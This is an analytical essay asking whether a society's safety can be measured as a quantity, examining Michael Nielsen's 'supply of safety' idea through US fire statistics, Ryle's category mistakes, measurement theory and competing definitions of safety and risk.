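# Can a Society's Safety Be Measured as a Quantity?

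## The claim that society can supply too much or too little safety

Safety, in everyday use, means protection from harm, and people usually ask whether a particular thing is safe, such as a bridge, a drug or a street at night. Economists, engineers and writers on technology also speak of safety as something a whole society has more or less of, and that laws, markets and customs produce in larger or smaller amounts. In this sense a country can have too little safety, as when a factory poisons a river and nobody stops it, or too much, as when rules against small dangers make useful things too expensive to build. People who talk this way seldom ask whether it makes literal sense to speak of amounts of safety, which is a question for philosophy and measurement theory as much as for safety engineering.

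Michael Nielsen, known for his work in quantum computing, now studies risks to humanity's survival at the Astera Institute. He set out the claim that society can supply too much or too little safety in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). The essay starts from the worry that deeper science produces more powerful technology, which lets individuals and small groups do more good and more damage. If their capacity for damage keeps growing, a single deranged person could eventually end civilization. But Nielsen notes that over the past four centuries, violence between people has declined and life has become safer, even as individual power has risen steeply. He takes up a common explanation, that cooperation, shared norms and institutions improved faster than technology grew dangerous. Humans, he writes, "have done a fantastic job increasing the supply of safety".

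Nielsen claims that institutions can systematically over-supply or under-supply safety. Nearly all his examples are of under-supply, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and carbon dioxide, where the harm came slowly or fell on people other than the buyer. He says much less about over-supply, though he asks whether a society can supply safety without stagnating and mentions the damage that overly strong regulators can do. Earlier the same year, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he had worried about a slide towards a culture that "absolutely prioritizes safety, to its own long-run detriment". He never says how much safety would be the right amount, and comes closest when he says that a civilization should supply safety sufficient to the power of its technologies.

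He uses the claim to turn attention from the device to the system around it. His account of refrigerators shows why. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Anyone who asked whether the new refrigerator was safe could truthfully have been told yes. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, scientists took decades to understand this, and it took an international treaty to get the chemicals out of use. Only someone asking about everyone's safety over a long period would have had a reason to look for this damage.

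Nielsen foresees the objection that this use of "safety" is a category error. He recalls a joke by the computer scientist Alan Kay about companies that had learned that interfaces matter but did not know whether to order them by the pound or by the yard, and he admits that one could make the same joke about him. He replies that the aggregated view is helpful, "albeit requires some care", but doesn't say what that care would involve. In a note, he adds that safety engineers may already have worked out something like this view, and he points to the units that health economists use to combine length and quality of life. Later he lists the meaning of "supply safety" among the things he has yet to make precise. He leaves it loose on purpose because he thinks early conceptual work goes better that way.

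That is a fair thing to say about a sketch, but it seems inconsistent with what he had written in January about a related idea, "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He complained then that funders were already spending money on a category nobody had defined well, and that poor conceptual foundations often lead to bad outcomes. The same complaint could be made about "the supply of safety" as soon as anyone starts funding it.

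Nielsen argues that safety has increased enormously on any plausible broad definition, such as the chance of suffering violence or death rates from all causes. If every definition agreed on the direction, nobody would need to choose one before saying that safety had increased, but their agreement would not show by how much. The definitions may not all agree, either. Nielsen later wrote in *Which Future?* (2026) that the great powers posed no risk of human extinction in 1900 but could plausibly threaten everyone by 1960. Someone who gives enough weight to the chance of the worst event could hold that the twentieth century made people less safe, even though most of them lived longer and more peacefully.

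### The vocabulary, applied to fire

Fire is a useful example for these terms, partly because Nielsen keeps returning to it. A pan of hot oil is a *hazard*, meaning anything that can cause harm. The *harm* is the death, injury or other loss that people want to avoid. *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026), published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American non-profit that publishes fire codes, reports that 1.39 million fires killed 3,920 people and did $19.1 billion of damage that year.

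*Risk* is the chance of a harm together with its size. Suppose a household has one chance in 500 each year of a kitchen fire that would cost it $20,000. The usual way to turn this risk into one number is to multiply the chance by the cost, which gives an expected harm of $40 a year. *Exposure* is how much contact people have with the hazard. A family that fries food every evening has more exposure than one that rarely cooks. A *protection* is a device, rule, practice or institution meant to reduce harm, whether or not it succeeds, such as a smoke alarm, a building code or a fire brigade.

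Exposure causes more trouble than it seems to. Take American home fires between 1980 and 2018, for which The Big Red Guide, a trade site for the fire industry, gives NFPA's figures. Deaths per million people dropped from 22.9 to 8.3. That rate is the product of two others, the number of fires per person and the number of deaths per fire:

deaths per person = (fires per person) × (deaths per fire)

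House fires in the United States fell from 3.2 per thousand people in 1980 to 1.1 in 2018. Dividing deaths by fires gives about 7.1 deaths per thousand fires in 1980 and about 7.5 in 2018. So the whole improvement came from fewer fires, and on these numbers, a person whose house caught fire was no more likely to survive than before. (Alarms may have helped people put out small fires that they then never reported, which would leave the worse ones in the count.) An analyst can correctly calculate that Americans became far safer, taking living in a house as the exposure, or slightly less safe, taking house fires as the exposure.

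### Spending, protections and the safety level

Someone who says that a country has increased its supply of fire safety might mean that it spends more on fire safety, that it has more alarms, sprinklers, hydrants and inspectors, or that its people are in fact better protected. The last of these is the *safety level*. People easily confuse the three because money buys protections and protections usually help. But a city can spend more on hydrants just by overpaying for them, and an inventory of alarms can include some with dead batteries.

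Some protections may lower the safety level. Nielsen's January 2024 notes discuss the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Many analysts argued that a country behind such a shield, though it looks purely defensive, would have less to fear from retaliation and so be more tempted to strike first. If they were right, building the shield would have made everyone less safe.

Nielsen's figure for fire shows how easily the meanings get confused. He writes in *Which Future?* that, as of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. His source is *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (2017), an NFPA-funded study by Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, engineers at the University at Buffalo. It puts the total cost for 2014 at $328.5 billion, but that includes $55.4 billion in fire losses. Americans spent the other $273.1 billion on fire protection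 and insurance. Nielsen had separated the two correctly the year before, in a postscript to *ASI existential risk* (2025), which gives $273 billion for defence and $55 billion in losses.

The slip hardly affects his argument that societies deal with fire by changing buildings, materials and institutions rather than by inventing a safe match, since $273 billion supports it as well as $328 billion does. But it matters a good deal for measurement. The total rises when people spend more on protection and also when fires kill more people, so it can't be a quantity of fire safety. Twice as many deaths in 2014 would have added $31.4 billion to it, at the price the engineers put on a life.

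Even the $273.1 billion total is open to question. It includes $46.9 billion for volunteer firefighters' unpaid time, which Zhuang and colleagues valued at the cost of replacing the volunteers with professionals. Another $23.6 billion is the net cost of insurance, which compensates people after a fire. Without these two items, the total is about $203 billion. But the engineers looked only at fires in buildings, and left out wildfires, vehicle fires, company fire brigades and the cost of improving protection in existing buildings. Spending on every kind of fire might well exceed $300 billion, but their report doesn't show that it does. The total also depends on the method. University at Buffalo's *The total cost of structural fires in the United States is…* (2017) mentions that an earlier NFPA report had put the total for 2011 at $328.7 billion, while the new method puts it at $297 billion.

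The change over time is more telling than the level. These are the figures from Zhuang and colleagues, in 2014 dollars:

| | 1980 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $113.5 billion | $273.1 billion | +140.6% |
| Losses | $105.0 billion | $55.4 billion | −47.2% |
| Total cost | $218.5 billion | $328.5 billion | +50.3% |

(The engineers also have the total falling from 7.6 to 1.9 per cent of GDP. The first of those shares appears to divide costs in 2014 dollars by a GDP in 1980 dollars, about $2.9 trillion, so the real fall was a good deal smaller.)

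The table doesn't show whether Americans over-supplied safety, although they spent $160 billion a year more in 2014 than in 1980 and their losses fell by only $50 billion a year. To judge that, we would need to know what losses would have been in 2014 without the extra spending, in a country with far more people and buildings than in 1980. Zhuang and colleagues call the savings very large and "impossible to calculate", so nobody knows how much safety the money bought. The table also doesn't show that the spending caused the decline. Losses would fall if fewer people smoked in bed, even if fire department budgets stayed the same.

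Since 2014, however, the safety level has fallen. According to the U.S. Fire Administration, fire deaths rose from 10.8 per million people in 2014 to 13.1 per million in 2023. We have to look at deaths, not just spending, to see this change. But deaths are also an imperfect measure, because a poorly protected town, with wooden houses and no fire brigade, can go a year without a fire.

### The phrase in Nielsen's later essays

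After 2024, Nielsen relies on the phrase more and defends it less. In a 2025 talk on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, he discusses alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their users and society intend. He argues that this research mostly provides safety that companies have a commercial reason to supply. In his view it leaves other kinds "critically undersupplied", above all the work of keeping cheap means of mass destruction from spreading. This is a stronger claim than his 2024 one, because he now compares two kinds of safety and argues that additional effort should go to one of them. In a note to the talk, he adds that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, never of the system alone. If so, nobody can measure a society's safety by certifying each of its machines separately and adding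 up the results.

By 2026 the supply of safety has become part of how he states his main problem. *Which Future?* recasts alignment as the question of how a civilization can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. He is still somewhat cautious, introducing the phrase as something "we might call" the supply of safety and describing his graphs as aids to intuition, not rigorous models. But "enough" implies an amount. Perhaps one can sometimes tell without a unit that a civilization had enough safety, because it survived, but this is known too late to guide anybody, and a civilization can also survive by luck.

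In an online comment on the 2025 talk, one reader reported trouble working out what Nielsen was advocating. He had named three programmes that aim to increase the supply of safety without defining any of them. The reader followed the links and summarised the programmes as slowing down dangerous things while speeding up beneficial ones, favouring decentralised defence, and advancing safety along with capability. The complaint was about the programmes rather than the phrase "supply of safety", but the summaries don't clarify the phrase either. They give directions to push in, with no way to tell afterwards whether the supply has gone up.

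Nielsen argued in 2024 that thinking of safety in the aggregate is helpful. This claim concerns the idea's usefulness and leaves open whether it is meaningful or measurable. "This society is safer than that one" may be true or false, or it may only have the grammar of such a statement. If it is true or false, it is unclear whether anyone could find out which for all hazards together, since even a single hazard in a single country gives one result per person and another per fire. It is also unclear whether the answer would help a legislature or an engineer decide anything that they could not decide by looking at fires, crashes and epidemics separately.

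## Whether it is a category error to speak of amounts of safety

The joke that Nielsen recalls comes from Alan Kay, who helped develop the windows and icons that personal computers now use. By the late 1980s the Macintosh had made interfaces fashionable, and Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, wrote that everyone seemed to want some without knowing whether to "order it by the yard or by the ton". (Nielsen remembers pounds and yards.) Yards measure length and tons measure weight, so Kay's customers don't know what kind of quantity they are buying, or whether it is a quantity at all. The economist Joan Robinson had complained in the 1950s that her colleagues never said what units they measured capital in.

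Kay also says that user interface is not a sandwich spread, and that putting the Macintosh style on a badly designed program is like putting Béarnaise sauce on a hot dog. This is a separate complaint. A good interface depends on the design of the whole program, so nobody can add it at the end, whatever the unit. An airline makes the same mistake if it thinks of safety as something its safety department adds to the flights, even though it can count its crashes.

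Nielsen imagines a critic who calls this use of "safety" both a category error and likely to mislead. These are separate objections, since a phrase can mislead people without being a category error. If the phrase is only misleading, people can keep using it with care, but they should stop if it is a category error.

### Looking for the university

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In "Descartes' Myth", the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another institution of the same sort, when it is just the way the others fit together. Ryle thought Descartes had made this mistake about the mind by treating it as a second thing alongside the body.

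Another of Ryle's examples is closer to safety. A foreigner watching cricket learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, and asks whose job it is to supply the team-spirit. But team-spirit is, roughly, how keenly the players do the jobs they have, not an extra job. Similarly, a town's safety isn't a further item alongside the alarms, the hydrants and the fire crew. Yet one team can surely have more team-spirit than another, and nothing in Ryle's example counts against saying so. The foreigner's mistake is to look for the player who supplies team-spirit, and a coach who says that the team has too little of it doesn't make that mistake.

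Ryle did not object to aggregates as such either. He says that people can talk sense about the Average Taxpayer, whom they could never meet in the street, and that they become confused only when they think of him as a fellow citizen.

Ryle also offers a test. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. A council that budgeted for hydrants, inspectors and safety would fail this test. The phrase "supply of safety" may lead people to make the same error, since suppliers usually deliver goods. Nielsen mostly avoids it, because he sees much of safety as spread through society and its surroundings.

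These examples don't define a category mistake, and Dancy (2014), in *Ryle and Strawson on category mistakes*, finds problems both in Ryle's account and in later attempts to improve it. Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts instead from clear cases, such as "The number two is blue". Ryle held that such sentences are meaningless, and for a while most philosophers agreed. W. V. O. Quine dissented, calling this view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

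Magidor gives several reasons to doubt that category errors are meaningless. "The thing I am thinking about is green" sounds odd if the speaker is thinking about the number two and ordinary if she is thinking about a pen, but whether the sentence has meaning doesn't depend on what she is thinking about. And "John said that the number two is green" could be true, which is hard to explain if "the number two is green" means nothing.

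On another account, a category mistake presupposes something false. "The number two is green" presupposes that numbers have colours, just as "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke. The denial, "The number two isn't green", sounds just as odd. But the oddness goes away if the speaker first states the presupposition as a condition, as in "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green".

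Anyone who says "Safety is under-supplied" assumes that there can be more or less safety and that something supplies it. The denial, "Safety isn't under-supplied in this country", sounds like an ordinary political opinion, whereas "Tuesday isn't under-supplied" sounds absurd. So most speakers seem to accept both assumptions about safety. They could all be wrong, though, and we can't find out from how sentences sound.

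Malik (2021), in *Criteria for Identifying Category Mistakes*, proposes a stricter test. A sentence is a sign of a category mistake only if neither its description nor any other in the same family, such as the colours or the shapes, could be true of its subject. "Whales are fish" is merely false, because whales are mammals, and "mammal" belongs to the same family as "fish". "Nixon is a square" is a category mistake if "square" means the shape, because no other geometrical shape would fit him either.

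The family of terms for safety is presumably "under-supplied", "over-supplied" and "adequately supplied". Anyone who accuses Nielsen of a category error in this sense must therefore deny that a society could have enough safety, or too much. A critic who tells him that we already have too much safety cannot consistently make this accusation. Malik observes that philosophers and others freely accuse their opponents of category errors, and I suspect few of them mean it this strictly.

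### The objection, premise by premise

Kay's joke suggests a more careful argument:

1. A society can over-supply or under-supply only what comes in amounts.
2. Amounts need a unit and a way of adding.
3. Safety has neither.
4. So it is meaningless to say that a society over-supplies or under-supplies safety.

Justice seems to be something that can be in short supply without coming in amounts. A country that keeps people in jail for six years awaiting trial has too little justice, and we can say so without a unit of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Aristotle classed justice and health as qualities, which have degrees, and separated them from quantities such as lines and numbers. Education has units such as years of schooling, but these measure time in class rather than learning, and a year at a bad school isn't equal to a year at a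 good one. Even without a better unit, we can say that a district with no school has too little education.

These judgements need only an order from less to more and a standard somewhere along it. So the argument uses "amount" in two senses. If an amount is only a degree, a society can under-supply only what comes in amounts, but amounts don't need a unit. If an amount must have a unit, the first premise is false, because a society can under-supply justice, which has no unit. No single sense of the word seems to make both premises true, as the argument requires.

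"Too little justice" may be a figure of speech that means only that the courts are unjust. If so, "safety is under-supplied" can likewise mean that people aren't safe enough, which is a reasonable claim. But Nielsen would then lose the economics that the word "supply" suggests, because a supply curve needs a quantity on one axis, and an order from less to more doesn't provide one.

### Where units come from

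Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can stand for relations among things. Its founders, among them Hermann von Helmholtz and Norman Campbell, often reasoned about rods. Anyone can put two rods side by side and see which is longer, and if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. That gives an order. Anyone can also lay rods end to end, and the total length is the same whichever rod goes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an order and a joining operation of this kind are enough to give each rod a number *m* such that:

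*a* is longer than *b* exactly when *m*(*a*) > *m*(*b*)

*m*(*a* joined to *b*) = *m*(*a*) + *m*(*b*)

We can then choose any rod as the unit, call its length 1, and measure each of the others by counting how many copies of the unit match it. Someone who chooses a different rod will get different numbers but will still agree that one rod is twice as long as another.

Many things can be ranked even though no operation joins them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. The last column applies his types to safety.

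| Scale | Example | Harmless changes | What it would let people say about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood groups | Any swap of labels | This death was a fire death, that one a drowning |
| Ordinal | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Any change that keeps the order | The country is safer than it was |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Safety rose more in the 1950s than in the 1960s |
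| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive number | The country is twice as safe as it was |

Suppose a historian can only rank a country's safety in 1900, 1950 and 2000. If she labels the three levels 1, 2 and 4, safety seems to have risen faster after 1950. If she labels them 1, 3 and 4, the ranking is the same, but safety seems to have risen faster before 1950. Her ranking therefore supports the claim that safety rose, but no claim about how fast. Nielsen says that safety has increased enormously, which a ranking alone can't support. Death rates can support it, but only if he uses them as a proxy for safety.

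Measurement theorists use "meaningless" in a technical sense, which makes the objection look better than it is. Thirty degrees Celsius is twice fifteen, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 86 and 59, and 86 is only about 1.5 times 59. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* classes "yesterday was *n* times as warm as today" as not meaningful on such scales, because its truth depends on the choice of scale. But everybody understands the sentence, and it isn't nonsense in the way that "The number two is blue" may be. If safety has no unit, "twice as safe" is meaningless in this technical sense, but "less safe than it should be" is not.

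### Adding without joining

Nobody can join one town's safety to another's as one joins two rods end to end. Campbell made the same point about sensations in the first half of the twentieth century, when psychologists were trying to measure how loud a sound seems to a listener. He argued that because sensations cannot be joined in this way, they cannot be measured in the fundamental way that length can. Stevens replied that any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement.

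According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Krantz and colleagues took a middle position in 1971. They agreed with Campbell that numbers must rest on observed relations, but disagreed that the relation has to be a joining operation. They relied on conjoint measurement, a method R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey had published in 1964. It builds scales for two attributes from their observed joint effect, such as the effect of temperature and pressure on the volume of a gas.

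Suppose a group of houses differ only in their wiring and number of alarms, and fire inspectors can rank them by safety but cannot assign a number to how safe each one is.

- A house with new wiring and no alarm ranks level with a house with old wiring and one alarm. So new wiring is worth as much as the first alarm.
- A house with new wiring and one alarm ranks level with a house with old wiring and two alarms. So new wiring is worth as much as the second alarm.

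It follows that the second alarm is worth as much as the first. The inspectors now have two equal steps of safety, and they got them from rankings alone. (The scale has no true zero, so they still couldn't call one house twice as safe as another.)

The method works only if the rankings are consistent with one another. For instance, new wiring must make a house safer however many alarms it has. Some protections would probably break this rule. A missile shield might make a country safer from a neighbour with three missiles but less safe from a rival that fears a first strike. It's also hard to see who could rank whole societies finely enough to find pairs that are equally safe. So the method may not give us a unit of safety in practice, but the lack of a joining operation doesn't rule it out.

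The history of psychology should make critics cautious about calling this a category error. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes agree with earlier critics that the models used in physics mostly didn't suit psychology, but write that those critics were wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement was impossible. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) extends the theory to things whose parts don't combine by simple addition.

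Michell (1997) argues that anyone who claims to measure an attribute takes on the scientific task of finding out whether it is a quantity, and that Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers by a rule let psychologists neglect that task. The same criticism applies to safety. A ministry that scores its cities' safety from 0 to 100 meets Stevens's definition, but it hasn't shown that going from 60 to 70 is as big an improvement as going from 80 to 90.

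### Whether safety has a unit or an order

For a single kind of harm, safety may have a unit and amounts that can be added. Deaths are easy to count and add. Expected harm also has a unit, since two households that each face an expected loss of $40 a year face an expected loss of $80 together.

Philosophers dispute whether safety is simply low risk. Even if it is, having a unit of risk doesn't determine what "twice as safe" means. Suppose someone's chance of dying in an accident falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Her risk has halved, so perhaps she is twice as safe. But her chance of surviving has risen from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent, which would make her only about 0.1 per cent safer. "Twice as safe" is therefore less clear than "half the risk". Adding different kinds of harm, such as burns and bankruptcies, also requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others.

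Where safety has no unit today, it might get one later. The Mohs scale only records which minerals scratch which, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later methods that put hardness on a ratio scale. It already made sense to call diamond harder than quartz before those methods existed. Aristotle listed hotness as a quality alongside justice and health, and hotness now has the Kelvin scale.

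A critic would do better to leave units alone and ask whether "safer than" gives even an order. Imagine three countries, ranked from safest to least safe on three hazards:

| | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | A | B | C |
| Crime | B | C | A |
| Disease | C | A | B |

Suppose one country counts as safer than another when it does better on most hazards. With three hazards, country A can be safer than B (on fire and disease), B safer than C (on fire and crime), and C safer than A (on crime and disease). This ranking is circular, so it isn't an order, and nobody could place a standard on it.

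A more cautious rule would call one country safer than another only if it does at least as well on every hazard and better on at least one. This rule never ranks countries in a circle, but it doesn't rank any of these three countries against each other. It would still allow some claims of under-supply, because a country that falls short of the standard on every hazard has too little safety. Most real countries will do well on some hazards and badly on others, and comparing them requires deciding how much each hazard counts.

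### Meaningless, vague or lumped together

People who call something a category error often have a milder complaint in mind, such as that the phrase is vague or ambiguous. "Enough safety" has no sharp boundary, but neither does "tall", and there are clear cases on both sides. A legislature can remove the vagueness by setting a standard. If it said that fire should kill no more than five people per million each year, the United States would be under-supplying fire safety, since the U.S. Fire Administration counted 13.1 deaths per million there in 2023. People could argue that five is the wrong number, but they would know what the claim meant. "Safety" is also ambiguous, as Nielsen allows, but speakers can resolve that by saying which definition they mean.

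Another complaint is that the phrase lumps unlike things together. In debates about technology, for example, acceleration and luddism are sometimes both called category errors because each treats two different things as one. Building more houses, power lines and ports changes the world in fairly predictable ways, while pushing ahead with AI or synthetic biology may not. But "progress should go faster" is a meaningful sentence and would pass Malik's test. It may be true of housing and false of engineered viruses, in which case anyone who accepts or rejects it whole is wrong about one of them. Distinguishing the two kinds of progress fixes this, whereas no distinction would make it meaningful to say that the number two has a colour.

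Nielsen should worry most about this complaint. A country might have too much playground safety and too little protection against pandemics. If a legislator heard only that the country supplies too little safety and tightened every rule, its playgrounds would get worse. Nielsen distinguishes some kinds of safety himself when he separates what markets provide from what they won't provide or will even oppose.

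Grouping different hazards together can still be useful. A hospital's overall death rate combines heart attacks with infections, but it is useful if poor nursing makes both more deadly. Nielsen speaks of safety in general because doing so makes people ask which institutions supply it well. That is a good reason if his cases of under-supply, from asbestos to carbon dioxide, all result from the same failure. Correcting that failure would reduce many hazards at once, without requiring a unit in which to add them up. If playground rules and pandemic defences go wrong for unrelated reasons, he would do better to discuss them separately.

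## What safety is and how it differs from low risk

Deciding whether playground rules and pandemic defences supply the same thing requires a definition of safety from a single hazard. Writers have defined safety as the absence of harm, as freedom from unacceptable risk and as low risk. The choice of definition affects whether something already safe can become safer, and so whether a society can have more safety than it needs.

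W. Tench, writing about aviation in 1985, called safety the absence of accidents. If this means that no accident happened, it counts luck as safety. Someone who plays Russian roulette and comes away unharmed wasn't safe. If it means that no accident could happen, then nothing is safe, because even a person who stays at home to avoid traffic can fall down the stairs. *Safety Engineering*, an encyclopedia article, treats absolute safety as an ideal that engineers can approach but never reach. They can achieve only relative safety, in which harm is unlikely but still possible.

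### Safety as a threshold

Standards bodies define safety in a way that a real product can meet. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. *Safety Management* (2013), from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, has a similar definition, which requires the risks of flying to be under control and at an acceptable level.

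On this definition, safety is a threshold. Suppose a regulator tolerates one chance in 100,000 per year that a footbridge will collapse, and a certain bridge has one chance in 200,000. The bridge is safe. If engineers strengthen it until the chance is one in 10 million, it is still safe, but it is no safer than before, because it was already free of intolerable risk. (Someone who has no debts doesn't become more debt-free by earning more.)

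Things that fall short of the threshold can still be closer to it or further from it. A machine with three intolerable hazards is further from being safe than a machine with one. So a society can have too little safety in this sense, and it can come closer to having enough, but it can never have too much, although it can give up too much to get it. If Nielsen means that institutions can produce an excess of safety itself, he needs a different definition.

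The threshold also changes over time. ISO/IEC tell the writers of standards to review the tolerable level of risk, especially when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. Suppose a country's yearly risk of dying on the roads falls from 10 to 5 in 100,000, while the tolerable level falls from 12 to 4. By this definition, its roads have gone from safe to unsafe even though the risk has halved. A historian who used the definition to compare two centuries would be judging each by what people tolerated at the time.

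Setting the threshold is hard even in a single industry. In 2013 ICAO required each state to establish an acceptable level of safety performance for its civil aviation. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) replaces that requirement with more basic ones from 26 November 2026, because states had found it difficult to establish such a level. A legislature setting an acceptable level for a whole society would probably find it harder, since aviation authorities have long accident records and only one kind of activity to consider.

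"Acceptable" does not always mean "safe" either. A dying patient may reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in five. Her surgeon can tell her that the risk is worth taking, but calling the operation safe would mislead her.

In their guide, ISO/IEC also describe "safe" as protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, and warn that the public takes it to mean protected from all hazards. This second account differs from the first, freedom from intolerable risk. When manufacturers first put CFCs into refrigerators, nobody recognized the hazard to the ozone layer, so the refrigerators were safe by the second account. They were arguably never safe by the first, since people refused to tolerate the risk once they understood it. The word "likely" is also a problem, because a safe reactor needs protection against a meltdown even though a meltdown is unlikely. ISO/IEC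 advise writers to replace "safe" and "safety" wherever possible, for instance by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

People use the word "safe" much as they use "flat". No floor is perfectly flat, but many are flat enough to call flat, and some of those are flatter than others. Likewise, nothing is completely safe, but many things are safe, and some of those are safer than others. These uses can look inconsistent, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2012 that safety is an inherently inconsistent concept, but they confuse nobody as long as the speaker's purpose is clear. Confusion arises when people switch between these uses, as when a company shows that its product meets a standard and its customers conclude that it can't hurt them.

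### Low risk, and how well anyone knows it

If an airline with an acceptable accident rate halves that rate, most people would say that flying with it has become safer. This fits the third definition, which treats safety as a matter of degree. Slides from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, set ICAO's definition beside one from a 2018 glossary by the Society for Risk Analysis. The glossary defines safety as the antonym of risk, so safety rises as risk falls. In many disciplines, risk means expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use in risk analysis to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors and adds that some analysts consider it the only correct one.

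Niklas Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety is more than the antonym of risk in this sense. They agreed that safety depends on how bad and how probable a harm is, but thought it also depends on how well people know these things. Philosophers call the lack of such knowledge *epistemic uncertainty*. Möller had already objected in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and that defining safety as the inverse of risk leaves out the gaps in people's knowledge.

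At two hypothetical chemical plants, an accident would do the same damage. For each plant, the engineers' best estimate is one chance in 10,000 of an accident per year. They base the estimate for the old plant on long experience with thousands of similar plants. The new plant uses an untried process, and its true chance of an accident might be as high as one in 100 per year or as low as one in a million.

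Someone who defines safety as low expected harm has to ask what "best estimate" means. Suppose it means the most likely figure. The engineers think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is right, a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is one in 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a million. Weighting each figure by how likely it is gives

(0.8 × 1/10,000) + (0.1 × 1/100) + (0.1 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/926

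The new plant's expected harm is therefore almost eleven times the old plant's, because an error that understates the risk adds far more expected harm than an error that overstates it takes away. On these numbers, the old plant is safer even if safety just means low expected harm.

But one in 10,000 could already be the average for the new type, as it roughly would be if there were a 1 per cent chance that the real figure is one in 100 and a 99 per cent chance that it is one in a million. Expected harm is then the same for both plants, but the uncertainty still matters. If a country builds a thousand plants of each type, the expected rate for each group is one accident every ten years. The old type will have accidents at about that rate. The new type will probably have almost none, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it will have about ten every year. A cautious government might therefore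 prefer the old type, while one that could close the new plants after the first few accidents might reasonably prefer the new type.

The definitions give these answers:

| If safety is… | Which plant is safer? |
|---|---|
| The absence of accidents | Neither, until one of them has an accident |
| The impossibility of accidents | Neither is safe |
| A best estimate below a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Neither, as both are safe |
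| A worst plausible figure below the same limit | The old plant, as the new one isn't safe |
| Low expected harm | The old plant if 1 in 10,000 is the most likely figure, neither if it is the average |
| Low harm, low probability and low uncertainty | The old plant |

If uncertainty counts as part of safety, research alone can make a plant safer. Suppose researchers study the new plant for a year and conclude that the estimate of one in 10,000 was right all along. By this definition, the plant is now safer than it was a year ago, even though nothing in it has changed. One could object that the plant was always this safe and people have only now found out. Möller concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety isn't attainable. He proposes an intersubjective one instead, which rests on shared knowledge and comes as close to objectivity as possible.

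Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), argues that several common engineering design principles make sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. One of the examples in Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) is the safety factor. Engineers who use a safety factor of 2 design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load they expect. This protects against heavy loads and weak steel, which often have known probabilities, and also against mistakes in the engineers' theory or in the design itself, for which nobody has useful figures.

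Hansson also imagines a ship that is practically unsinkable according to a risk analysis, so that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per expected life saved. He thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

A defender of expected harm can agree that the ship should have lifeboats. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly mistaken and the real chance is one in 1,000. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. The cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to about $1 million, and lifeboats look sensible again. Hansson doubts that anyone can make this correction accurately, because the calculation would have to allow for its own errors. So the dispute depends largely on whether people can put a probability on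 everything they don't know. If they can't, expected harm leaves out something that matters to safety.

Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has replied that safety is the antonym of risk on some conceptions of risk. In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, he counts as myths the ideas that risk equals the expected value and that probabilities can express it. If risk includes uncertainty, the new plant is both riskier and less safe, so the two words are opposites. Aven's opponents would also worry about the new plant, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about the word "risk". But it matters when people read statistics, because a table of expected deaths leaves out uncertainty whichever definition of risk they prefer.

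Including uncertainty also makes safety harder to measure. If the estimate for the new plant were one in 20,000, the plant would do better on probability but worse on uncertainty. Somebody would have to decide how far the lower probability makes up for the greater uncertainty, and researchers have no agreed scale of uncertainty.

### Feeling safe, and safe from what

People can overestimate or underestimate the danger they are in. In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), Aven argues that risk is not the same as the perception of risk. He seems right, since people who fear even the smallest dose of a chemical can be mistaken about what it will do to them.

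But people who distrust expert estimates aren't always mistaken. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that most of the risk for a non-expert may lie in the possibility that the experts are wrong. He gives the example of a revolver he has checked and found empty. He might say he knows it is unloaded, and still object if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger.

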